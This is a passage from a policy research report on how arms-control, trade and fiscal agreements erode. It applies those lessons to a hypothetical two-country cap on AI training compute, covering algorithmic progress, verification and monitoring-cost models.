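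The resistance seems to have preserved much of the restraint. In *Weighing the Evidence*, an advocacy paper supporting missile defence, the Heritage Foundation complained that the narrow interpretation was preventing scientists from building on their early breakthroughs. But a permissive reading remained official policy under Reagan and the first President Bush, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The Clinton administration dropped it in 1993.

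Clinton's officials then tried negotiating side agreements on which former Soviet republics would inherit the treaty and which shorter-range defences it allowed. Spring (1997), in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, argued that the agreements altered the treaty and needed the Senate's consent. Spring opposed the treaty, but his constitutional argument was much the same as the one its defenders had made against Reagan. The agreements never took effect. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

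Because the reinterpretation was blocked, a later president who wanted defences that the treaty forbade had to withdraw openly, which gave Russia six months to prepare. An AI agreement might not have the same protection on both sides. Nunn had the records of the ratification debate and a vote on the defence budget, but few legislators in a one-party state could use such powers against their own government. If Y privately decided that "training run" did not include further training, X might learn of it only from an inspection.

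### Penalties for European budget deficits

A similar struggle arose over the penalties in the EU's Stability and Growth Pact. Under the 1997 pact, countries that use the euro must keep their annual budget deficits within 3% of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors them and recommends action, but the member states' finance ministers decide. France and Germany had exceeded the limit since 2002. In October 2003 the Commission recommended giving France formal notice to cut its deficit, the last step before fines, and in November it recommended the same for Germany.

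The ministers voted on 25 November and did not reach the required majority. They put the proceedings on hold and issued milder recommendations instead, according to the European Court of Justice, which heard the Commission's challenge. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, an academic analysis, identifies an obvious weakness in the procedure, which is that every minister who judges another country may one day be judged the same way.

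In July 2004 the court annulled the suspension because ministers could not replace the pact's procedure with one of their own, but it did not require them to vote for penalties. DW's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004) reported that a German finance ministry spokesman welcomed the ruling and said there was "no automatism" in the process.

In 2005 EU governments loosened their rules on budget deficits. Previously, a country could normally claim the exception for a severe recession only if its output had fallen by 2% in a year. After the change, any fall qualified, as did a long period of very slow growth. Governments also got longer deadlines and more factors to cite in their defence. There was a reasonable argument for the change, since forcing a country to cut spending in a recession can deepen the recession. But France and Germany, which had just escaped punishment under the old rules,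 were among the governments that wanted it. The reform doesn't fully explain the debt crisis that followed, because Ireland and Spain had kept within the deficit limit before 2008.

After that crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule. Since 2011, when the Commission recommends a fine against a euro country, the fine stands unless a weighted majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Under this rule, France and Germany could not have escaped such a recommendation as they did in 2003. The first serious test of the new rule came in 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits. The Commission then recommended a fine of zero for each, and the ministers accepted. The same year, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained its leniency towards France by saying "because it is France".

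The EU has imposed two fines under the 2011 rules for false statistics, about €19 million on Spain in 2015 and €27 million on Austria in 2018, both over regional accounts. When it opened new proceedings against seven countries in July 2024, including France and Italy, it had never fined a country for an excessive deficit. Earlier proceedings may have had some effect without fines, since by mid-2019 every country under them had cut its deficit enough to leave them, although economic recovery probably accounted for much of the reduction.

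Reversed voting made it harder for ministers to block a penalty, but the Commission still had to recommend one, and it had its own political reasons not to. Enforcement of an AI agreement with a similar rule would depend on whoever proposes penalties. If X and Y appointed a technical director who alone could propose penalties, both would press the director to propose none.

### A test for harmful changes

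Some loosening is sensible. The EU, for example, suspended its deficit limits in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the suspension ended after 2023. Four questions help to separate such cases from harmful ones: whether new evidence about the risk prompted the change, who asked for it, whether it replaces the protection it removes, and whether it expires.

| Change | New evidence on risk? | Who asked? | Replacement? | Expiry? |
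|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm waiver, 1955 | No, a conflict with domestic law | The country it freed | Only consultation and reports | None |
| Textile exemption, 1961–1994 | Rising imports, but little to justify decades of special rules | Importing countries, led by the United States | Guaranteed growth for exporters | Yes, but the parties kept renewing it |
| Broad reading of the ABM Treaty, 1985 | No, a new weapons programme | The government it freed | None | None |
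| Looser deficit rules, 2005 | Partly, from experience of weak growth | Governments that included the main violators | Partly, through budget goals for each country | None |

The third question matters most, because replacing a safeguard with an equally strong one does little harm, whoever wanted the change. The second is mainly a reason to examine the evidence more closely, since a party that asks for its own obligations to be eased may have a good case. The fourth is weak by itself, because the textile quotas had an expiry date at every stage. The test also works for changes that postpone a rule, such as the delays to the EU's AI Act, and for changes that tighten one, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments to its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

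Suppose that in the third year of the hypothetical agreement, Y asks the joint commission to raise the cap from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Y's developers have tested the largest permitted models and found that these models reliably obey instructions and do not try to deceive their overseers.

The finding is new evidence, but it concerns models trained with at most 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with three times as much might behave differently. The case would be stronger if researchers had correctly predicted, several times in a row, how the models' behaviour would change with size. Y's developers would profit from a higher cap, so X's scientists would also need to repeat the tests and see every result, including any the developers chose not to publish. X's agreement would prove little if its own companies also wanted a higher cap.

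A deeper problem with Y's request is that a safety finding addresses only one of the cap's two purposes. The cap keeps dangerous systems from being built, but it also stops either country from gaining a decisive lead. Even a perfectly obedient model could give Y a military advantage, and its obedience would make it more useful to Y's government. To replace the protection against a decisive lead, Y could let X's inspectors stay on site throughout each larger run, and both countries could accept the same limit on the number of such runs.

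An expiry date would help less than it did with budget deficits. The cap could return to 10²⁵ FLOP after a year unless both countries voted to renew the increase, but Y would keep every model it had trained in the meantime. X should therefore refuse the request as it stands. It could reasonably offer one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each country, with inspectors present, and require both sides to test the results before any second run.

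## What statistics on many treaties show

The 9M729 missile and the American farm waiver are well documented because something went wrong. To estimate how often agreements weaken, researchers need lists that also include agreements that get little attention. Several such lists exist, but none measures erosion directly, and most leave out agreements between two states.

### How often institutions die or stop working

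The longest record covers intergovernmental organisations, which have at least three member states, a permanent headquarters and regular meetings. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died, after an average of 23 years. About 29% of existing organisations died during the 1940s, compared with 5% during the 1980s and 18% during the 1990s, after the Cold War ended.

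Successors replaced 61 of the dead organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. Excluding these reorganisations, about a fifth of the 561 organisations ended outright. These include 48 that became inactive without a formal decision, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted as dead after ten years without activity. An organisation that met every year but achieved nothing would still count as alive.

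In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) tried to identify such cases among 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. For each year, she checked whether an organisation was active and whether its members traded as much as a standard model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar facts. She called an active organisation a "zombie" if its members traded less than predicted. Across the period, about 52% of organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

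Zombie organisations are the closest match in these statistics to eroded agreements, and they were almost four times as common as dead ones. But the measure is crude, since members may trade little because they make similar goods, or trade a lot because of some other agreement. A similar measure would also be hard to build for AI, because no tested model predicts how much compute a country would have used without a treaty. In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past levels. This needs no such prediction, but it doesn't show whether the activity achieves anything.

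Zombie organisations can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 and resumed after the Arab Spring. In Gray's data, organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and were based in cities where skilled people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the American government gives its diplomats there. Independence may help keep an organisation alive, but governments may also give more independence to a secretariat that already works well.

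### Why counting exits misses erosion

Treaty withdrawals are easier to count than treaties that survive in name only, because a government that leaves usually sends a formal notice. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and withdrew from them 1,547 times. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had at least one member withdraw.

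Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* used different counting rules and found 1,430 withdrawals from 2,579 treaties between 1945 and 2010. In 572 of these withdrawals, one state left while the others stayed. Schmidt then studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to withdraw from a treaty on its own, and only nine of these involved security treaties.

These figures can make treaties look sturdier than they are, because a state can break a treaty without leaving it. The Soviet Union never withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention, so it would count as a loyal member in exit data even while it ran a secret weapons programme. Schmidt acknowledges that the UN's records miss states that stop complying without giving notice. The records also include exits that did no harm. Under some labour conventions, for example, a state that ratifies the revised version automatically leaves the old one.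 Even a hostile exit may eventually help an institution. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can prompt reform.

A low exit rate could be a sign of erosion. Schmidt found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years than comparable states outside the treaty did. A government that expects to lose future agreements by leaving has a reason to stay in and quietly do less.

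### Which treaties change what states do

An institution can survive without restraining anyone, so some researchers measure effects rather than survival. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the largest such study in 2022. They looked for every quantitative evaluation of treaties among more than two countries. Democracy Without Borders reports that the researchers went through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. They then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

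Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

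The evaluations measured things as different as child labour and pollution, so the researchers made the results comparable by converting each one into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. But a z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. If one study estimates an effect of 2 with an uncertainty of 1, its z-statistic is 2. A study with four times as much data could find the same effect with an uncertainty of 0.5, for a z-statistic of 4. The averages are therefore better evidence about whether treaties have an effect than about how large that effect is.

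The result on enforcement supports the enforcement school, since oversight deters few violations if no one responds to the ones it detects. Trade treaties seem to be an exception. Enforcement mechanisms made no difference to them, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Poirier. This may be because a country harmed by a trade violation can raise its own tariffs whether or not the treaty provides for penalties.

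Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also tended to have larger effects, perhaps because larger groups of governments dilute a text until everyone can accept it. Yet Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with more members were less likely to cease to exist. Both findings could be true if large institutions last partly because they require little of their members. A designer who copied the features of long-lived institutions might produce an agreement that lasts because it doesn't restrain its members.

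*Scraps of Paper?* (2003), by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, gives a more hopeful view of oversight. Fortna examined 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War and measured how long each pair of enemies stayed at peace. She accounted for other conditions that affect peace, including how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and the two sides' relative strength. Peace lasted longer where the parties had created demilitarised zones, accepted peacekeepers, obtained guarantees from outside powers or set up joint commissions to settle disputes.

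Fortna's sample is small, and a return to war is much easier to see than a gradual loss of restraint. But a ceasefire between two armed rivals is more like the agreement between X and Y than a human rights treaty with 150 members is. This rivalry may also explain why monitoring helped in her cases and not in Hoffman's. An army that sees its enemy crossing the ceasefire line will probably respond, so better information is useful to it. Few governments will punish another for how it treats its own citizens, however good the reports are.

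### Oversight and ratification in arms control

The most relevant list is a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden. Unlike the lists of organisations and multilateral treaties, it includes bilateral agreements. Two teams analysed it during a two-day event in April 2026.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. An independent body can check what states are doing at the first level, states report on themselves at the second, they can only raise concerns with one another at the third, and there is no oversight at the fourth. The fourth level was the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the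 2010s. One of those two was New START, which expired in February 2026.

The decline is real but probably less steep than it looks from these numbers. They cover only new agreements, so they leave out continuing inspections such as those under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Wan and colleagues also class the SALT agreements of the 1970s as having independent inspection, although the two superpowers checked compliance mainly with their own satellites. Satellite monitoring also complicates the 40% figure, because a treaty without formal oversight may still cover weapons that each side can count for itself. The analysis did not test whether agreements with more oversight lasted longer or worked better.

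In *Signed but Not Sealed*, the other team (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues) studied states that sign a treaty but do not ratify it, and so are not bound by it. About a quarter of the signatories of both the Outer Space Treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty had not ratified, though more recent UN figures for the Arms Trade Treaty are lower. The team tested whether the gap between signatures and ratifications depended on the number of verification methods, on procedures for compliance and disputes, or on whether a treaty had two parties or many. It found no statistically significant relationship. If anything, the gap was slightly smaller for treaties with more demanding verification.

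This is mild evidence against the fear that strict inspection drives states away, but the test covers only states that had already signed. A government that found the inspections intolerable would probably have refused to sign or bargained for weaker ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap. They base this on earlier research and individual cases, not on the database. They cite the United States, where ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and note that a long delay gives a new government time to take office and reverse the country's position.

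### Why the comparisons can mislead

States choose which agreements to join, so a treaty can look effective even when it has no effect. Suppose ten of twenty states already plan to keep their training runs below 10²⁵ FLOP, and only those ten sign a treaty requiring it. Every member stays below the limit and every non-member exceeds it, even though the treaty hasn't changed any state's behavior.

The bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is. In Hoffman's study, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was the treaty most strongly associated with harmful effects, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they expect few consequences for violations. If those governments were already becoming more repressive, the association may reflect which governments signed rather than what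 the treaty did.

The same study found larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. This difference is hard to interpret. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may influence governments, but governments may also sign when they have decided to change their policy anyway.

The choice of design creates a similar problem, because parties that trust each other may find it easier to agree on inspections. Suppose there are 100 agreements. Fifty are easy and each has a 10% chance of failing, and the other 50 are hard and each has a 50% chance. The table shows what a researcher would see under two assumptions about inspections.

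| True effect of inspections | Agreements that have them | Failures with inspections | Failures without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 easy, 10 hard | 18% | 42% |
| They halve the risk | 10 easy, 40 hard | 21% | 18% |

In the first row, inspections have no effect, yet they appear to prevent more than half of the failures. In the second, they halve the risk of failure but appear slightly harmful, because states mostly used them where trouble was likely. Researchers can correct for differences they can measure, as Fortna did with the cost of a war, but it is much harder to measure how badly two governments want an agreement to succeed.

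Wan and colleagues argue that inspection agreements surged in the 1990s because rivals trusted each other enough to accept checks but still felt vulnerable. If those agreements did well, inspections and good relations could both have contributed, but someone who simply compared treaties with and without inspections would credit the inspections alone.

### From a yearly risk to a ten-year risk

A small yearly risk adds up over the life of an agreement. If the chance of failure is r each year, the chance of at least one failure within n years is

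1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

An agreement with a 3% chance of failing each year has a 26% chance of failing within ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If the yearly chance is 5%, the ten-year chance is 40%.

| Yearly chance of failure | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's death rates give a rough idea of which row of the table is realistic. Spread evenly over each decade, they come to about 3.4% a year in the 1940s, 0.5% in the 1980s and 2% in the 1990s. These rates include mergers and successions, so the rate of outright endings was lower. But they exclude "zombies", organisations that survived without doing their job, which Gray's results suggest are common. Gray's 38% figure for zombies can't be added as a yearly risk, because an organisation that is a zombie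 for thirty years is counted in each of those years. Nobody has measured the yearly rate at which agreements erode, so the 3% and 5% rates are illustrations.

The definition of failure can matter more than the choice between those two figures. Suppose that each year the agreement between X and Y has a 1% chance of collapsing openly and a 4% chance of eroding badly. The ten-year risk of failure is about 10% if only open collapse counts, and about 40% if bad erosion counts too.

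The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same each year and that the forecaster knows what it is. If X thinks that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is 5%, but the ten-year risk is 35%, not the 40% that a known yearly risk of 5% would give. X should become more optimistic as time passes, because an agreement that survives is more likely to be one with the lower risk. After five good years, X's estimate for the next year would fall to about 4.2%. This works only if X can tell a good year from a bad one. Five years in which the agreement merely stayed in force would justify much less optimism.

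### Whether an AI agreement would do better or worse

Several findings suggest that a slowdown agreement would be at higher risk than the average institution. It would be new, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations are most likely to die in their first three decades. It would deal with security, and security organisations did worse than economic ones in the one of her two models that counted successors and mergers as survival. It would also be ambitious, and in one of Gray's models, organisations with more ambitious goals were more often dead. Neither of the last two results is strong. Technical progress could add a risk that hardly affects a postal union or a fishing commission.

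Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that, unlike an army, a company can move to a country with laxer rules. If X and Y enforced their cap strictly, some developers might try to move to a state outside the agreement, and both governments would then face added pressure to relax the cap.

On the other hand, X and Y would be the only two parties, so each could punish the other without waiting for a hundred governments to agree. They would also have far more at stake than members of a dormant trade group, who lose little by neglecting it. The agreement might need to last only a decade or two, whereas the Universal Postal Union has existed since 1874.

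Domestic opposition to an agreement could also help it last. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (Nzelibe, 2018) argues that treaties are most fragile when governments negotiated them without conflict among domestic groups. A slowdown agreement would hurt powerful companies, so its supporters would probably have to build a strong coalition to pass it, and that coalition could defend it later. This protection might be weaker in a one-party state, where supporters would be less free to criticise their government for letting the agreement weaken.

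On balance, 5% a year is a more sensible starting estimate than 3% for the combined risk of collapse and serious erosion, though the evidence does not rule out 2% or 10%. If better-designed rules cut the yearly risk from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of either outcome within ten years would fall from 40% to 22%.

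## How technical progress weakens a limit that nobody has changed

The SALT agreements of the 1970s are a clear case of technological drift. In the SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers each side had for five years. As the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains, the agreement did not address warheads, so both sides could enlarge their forces by putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at different targets.

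The United States kept 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-launched missiles from 1967 on, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The total was still 1,710 in the late 1970s, but the missiles carried far more weapons.

| American missile | Number | Separately aimed warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Older land-based missiles | 504 | 1 | 504 |
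| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | About 10 | About 4,960 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| All | 1,710 | | About 7,270 |

The number of targets these missiles could hit had more than quadrupled since 1970, when the first multiple warheads entered service. Soviet warhead numbers also more than doubled during the decade.

The negotiators foresaw this problem. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the talks opened about a year late, in 1969, and during the delay the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The United States therefore had little reason to give them up. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but by then both countries had deployed them in large numbers, and the treaty never entered into force. The negotiators of an AI agreement would also know about the relevant technology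 in advance, and the leading country might likewise prefer to leave it out of the agreement.

### What a fixed compute cap permits after three years

Algorithmic progress, the improvement of training methods and data, does to a compute cap what multiple warheads did to the launcher limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap C can match a run that would have needed this much computation at signing:

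C × gᵗ

At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3³, or 27, in three years. Under the hypothetical agreement between X and Y, a legal run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. After three years of tenfold gains, a run at the cap would match a run 1,000 times as large carried out at the start.

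The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If X and Y signed when the largest runs were at that level, their cap would at first set developers back by a factor of ten. The last column of the table shows how long that setback would last.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain at the cap after 3 years | Time until a tenfold setback disappears |
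|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 year |
| 50 times | 125,000 times | 7 months |

X and Y could keep the restraint constant by lowering the cap at the same rate. If that rate were tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP in three years. Ten H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about a month, if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so inspectors would have to watch university laboratories and small companies as well as large data centres. A formula could lower the cap automatically, but somebody would have to choose the rate. Ho's range implies dividing the cap by anything from 8 to 125,000 after three years.

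Progress also makes hidden clusters more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. X and Y do not have to declare data centres with 1,000 H100s or fewer. At signing, an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A year later, at the tenfold rate, it could produce an equally capable model in 29 days. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if a single consumer chip could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably could no longer control AI by controlling compute.

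### Why nobody knows the rate

Researchers usually estimate the rate by comparing the training compute of models with similar capability. Few developers publish those figures, so a handful of models can determine the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but called the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Applied to this pair alone, the method implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

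Some of the highest estimates, such as the one in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measure how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A strict cap would eventually slow this kind of progress, because nobody could legally train better models to distill. But developers could still distill models trained before the agreement for years afterward.

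A cap might slow other gains too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If many improvements help mainly in larger runs, part of the measured progress came from training runs getting larger, and a cap would stop that growth. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

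Falling prices are a poor measure of how fast a training cap loosens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts efficiency gains of about threefold a year with falls of 9 to 900 times in the price of using AI for a given task. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins lower that price even if training methods don't improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate technical progress by looking at models that anyone can run, where competition keeps margins low, and then adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. The result still measures the efficiency of running a model rather than training one.

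Automated research could push the rate up. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this requires AI systems to take over research tasks quickly enough and to produce enough additional research from each chip. The second condition is harder to meet: the efficiency of AI researchers must more than double each time total research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and large experiments, so a cap might prevent some of these accelerations. The agreement between X and Y would still let developers run as many AI researchers as they could afford.

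A planner should probably expect a figure between threefold and tenfold for the first few years after signing. Even at the lower figure, X and Y would retain little of their original restraint by their first review.

### Gains that a training cap does not count

Developers also improve models after the initial training run through post-training, for instance by rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. A cap can cover post-training if it counts all the computation that goes into a model, but an agreement that counts only the initial run would miss it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

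Developers also used post-training to teach models to reason at length before answering. On some science and mathematics tests, this improved early reasoning models as much as roughly ten times more training compute would have. If X and Y's developers gained 27-fold from better initial training over three years and another tenfold from a post-training method that the cap did not count, a run at the limit would match a run 270 times as large with the old methods. Ho's tenfold yearly estimate already includes post-training, so multiplying it by the extra factor would count those gains twice.

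A training cap also doesn't limit how long a model works on a problem or how many copies a developer runs. Under SALT I, a missile counted once however many warheads it carried. Under a training cap, a model counts once whether its owner runs one copy for a minute or a million copies for a year. As long as dangerous uses need a lot of computation, inspectors could look for them in the large data centres they already visit. But Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run.

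Barnett therefore thinks that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This method would fail if researchers moved to uncooperative countries or if AI systems did the research. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so late restrictions would leave countries with the training methods they had already learned.

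### How growing compute shortens the response window

An agreement can weaken even if research restrictions work perfectly and capabilities do not advance. Gan's model of an AI pause uses payoffs to determine when cheating is worthwhile, and it also includes the effects of countries continuing to add chips.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less left to copy, so the follower takes longer than six months to draw level. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs is

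lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, a six-month lead lasts 12 months.

Under the agreement both countries pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But their compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts a breakout a year into the pause has twice the research capacity it had at the start, so it catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme. Gan sets that delay to zero in the main example.

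A shorter window requires more monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme. The chance of exposing one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With Gan's payoffs, a breakout stops being attractive once that chance reaches 32%, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Each unit of m lowers a country's payoff by 27, and cooperating raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

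| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The two limits on m meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth.

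The countries in Gan's model would then refuse to pay. Real governments might instead renew the old inspection budget without noticing that it was no longer enough. If they kept m at its starting level, the chance of exposing a breakout in time would fall from 32% to about 17% by month 24. The agreement's text, the gap between the countries and the number of inspections would all look the same as on the first day.

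The parties could delay this. If they also agreed that the follower would match the leader's safety research, and verified it, cooperation would be less risky and so worth more. Gan supposes that this lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before development restarts. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay in restarting brings the date forward to month 10.9. If the countries had equal compute and one was six months behind, the window would start at only 4.4 months, so they could not sustain an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

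Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and derives the diffusion figures from them. The payoffs, the monitoring cost, the growth of compute and the fixed 12 months the follower has to respond to a breakout by the leader are illustrative. Recent data suggest that compute is growing more slowly than Gan assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If total compute grew at that pace, the window would shrink more slowly. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than any of the dates, which Gan says are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

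In the model, being overtaken is also a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but, after restarting, still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The shrinking window matters much less if a temporary lead gives the follower no lasting advantage.

### "Dry tinder" and the case for limiting hardware

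The window shrinks in Gan's model because compute keeps growing, and Plan A deliberately allows that growth. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares the extra chips to dry tinder piled beside a fire. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the resulting systems speed it up further. From about 2030, Plan A holds software just short of such an explosion while countries keep building data centres.

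In the scenario, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in total. Davidson uses an estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times faster, taking about two weeks instead of a year. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it would run about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

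These speeds are very uncertain. In its list of suggested research, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds when compute increases, a hundredfold increase would make the explosion 12 to 64 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take roughly six days to a month.

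Plan A's participating governments can forbid published algorithms that they consider too dangerous. A defector could adopt all of these almost at once, which could speed up a breakout. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to attempt one, and each might move first for fear that another would. Plan A is meant to deter this by threatening to destroy a defector's data centres, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat.

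Davidson suggests doing the reverse, at least at first. Governments would stop the construction of AI data centres and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If this proved unsafe, they could bring more chips into use later. Starting with hardware growth would be harder to undo, because governments would have to destroy data centres and factories that companies and citizens had come to depend on. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A based on limiting compute could be easier to enforce.

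Advancing AI through software instead of more compute has safety drawbacks. Developers with little compute have more reason to use efficient models whose reasoning nobody can read, instead of large models that reason in text people can check. Software advances would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that help only very large training runs, because small secret projects could not use them. One reader replied to Forethought that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern, since officials can count chips more easily than they can agree on which research to allow.

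Another reply is that extra chips cannot speed up everything. A reader of the Forethought essay pointed out that no amount of compute can make a week-long experiment give its result sooner. Epoch AI makes the related point that even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results. Both objections count strongly against compressing a year of progress into a day, but less strongly against compressing it into a few months, which could still be faster than a government could respond.

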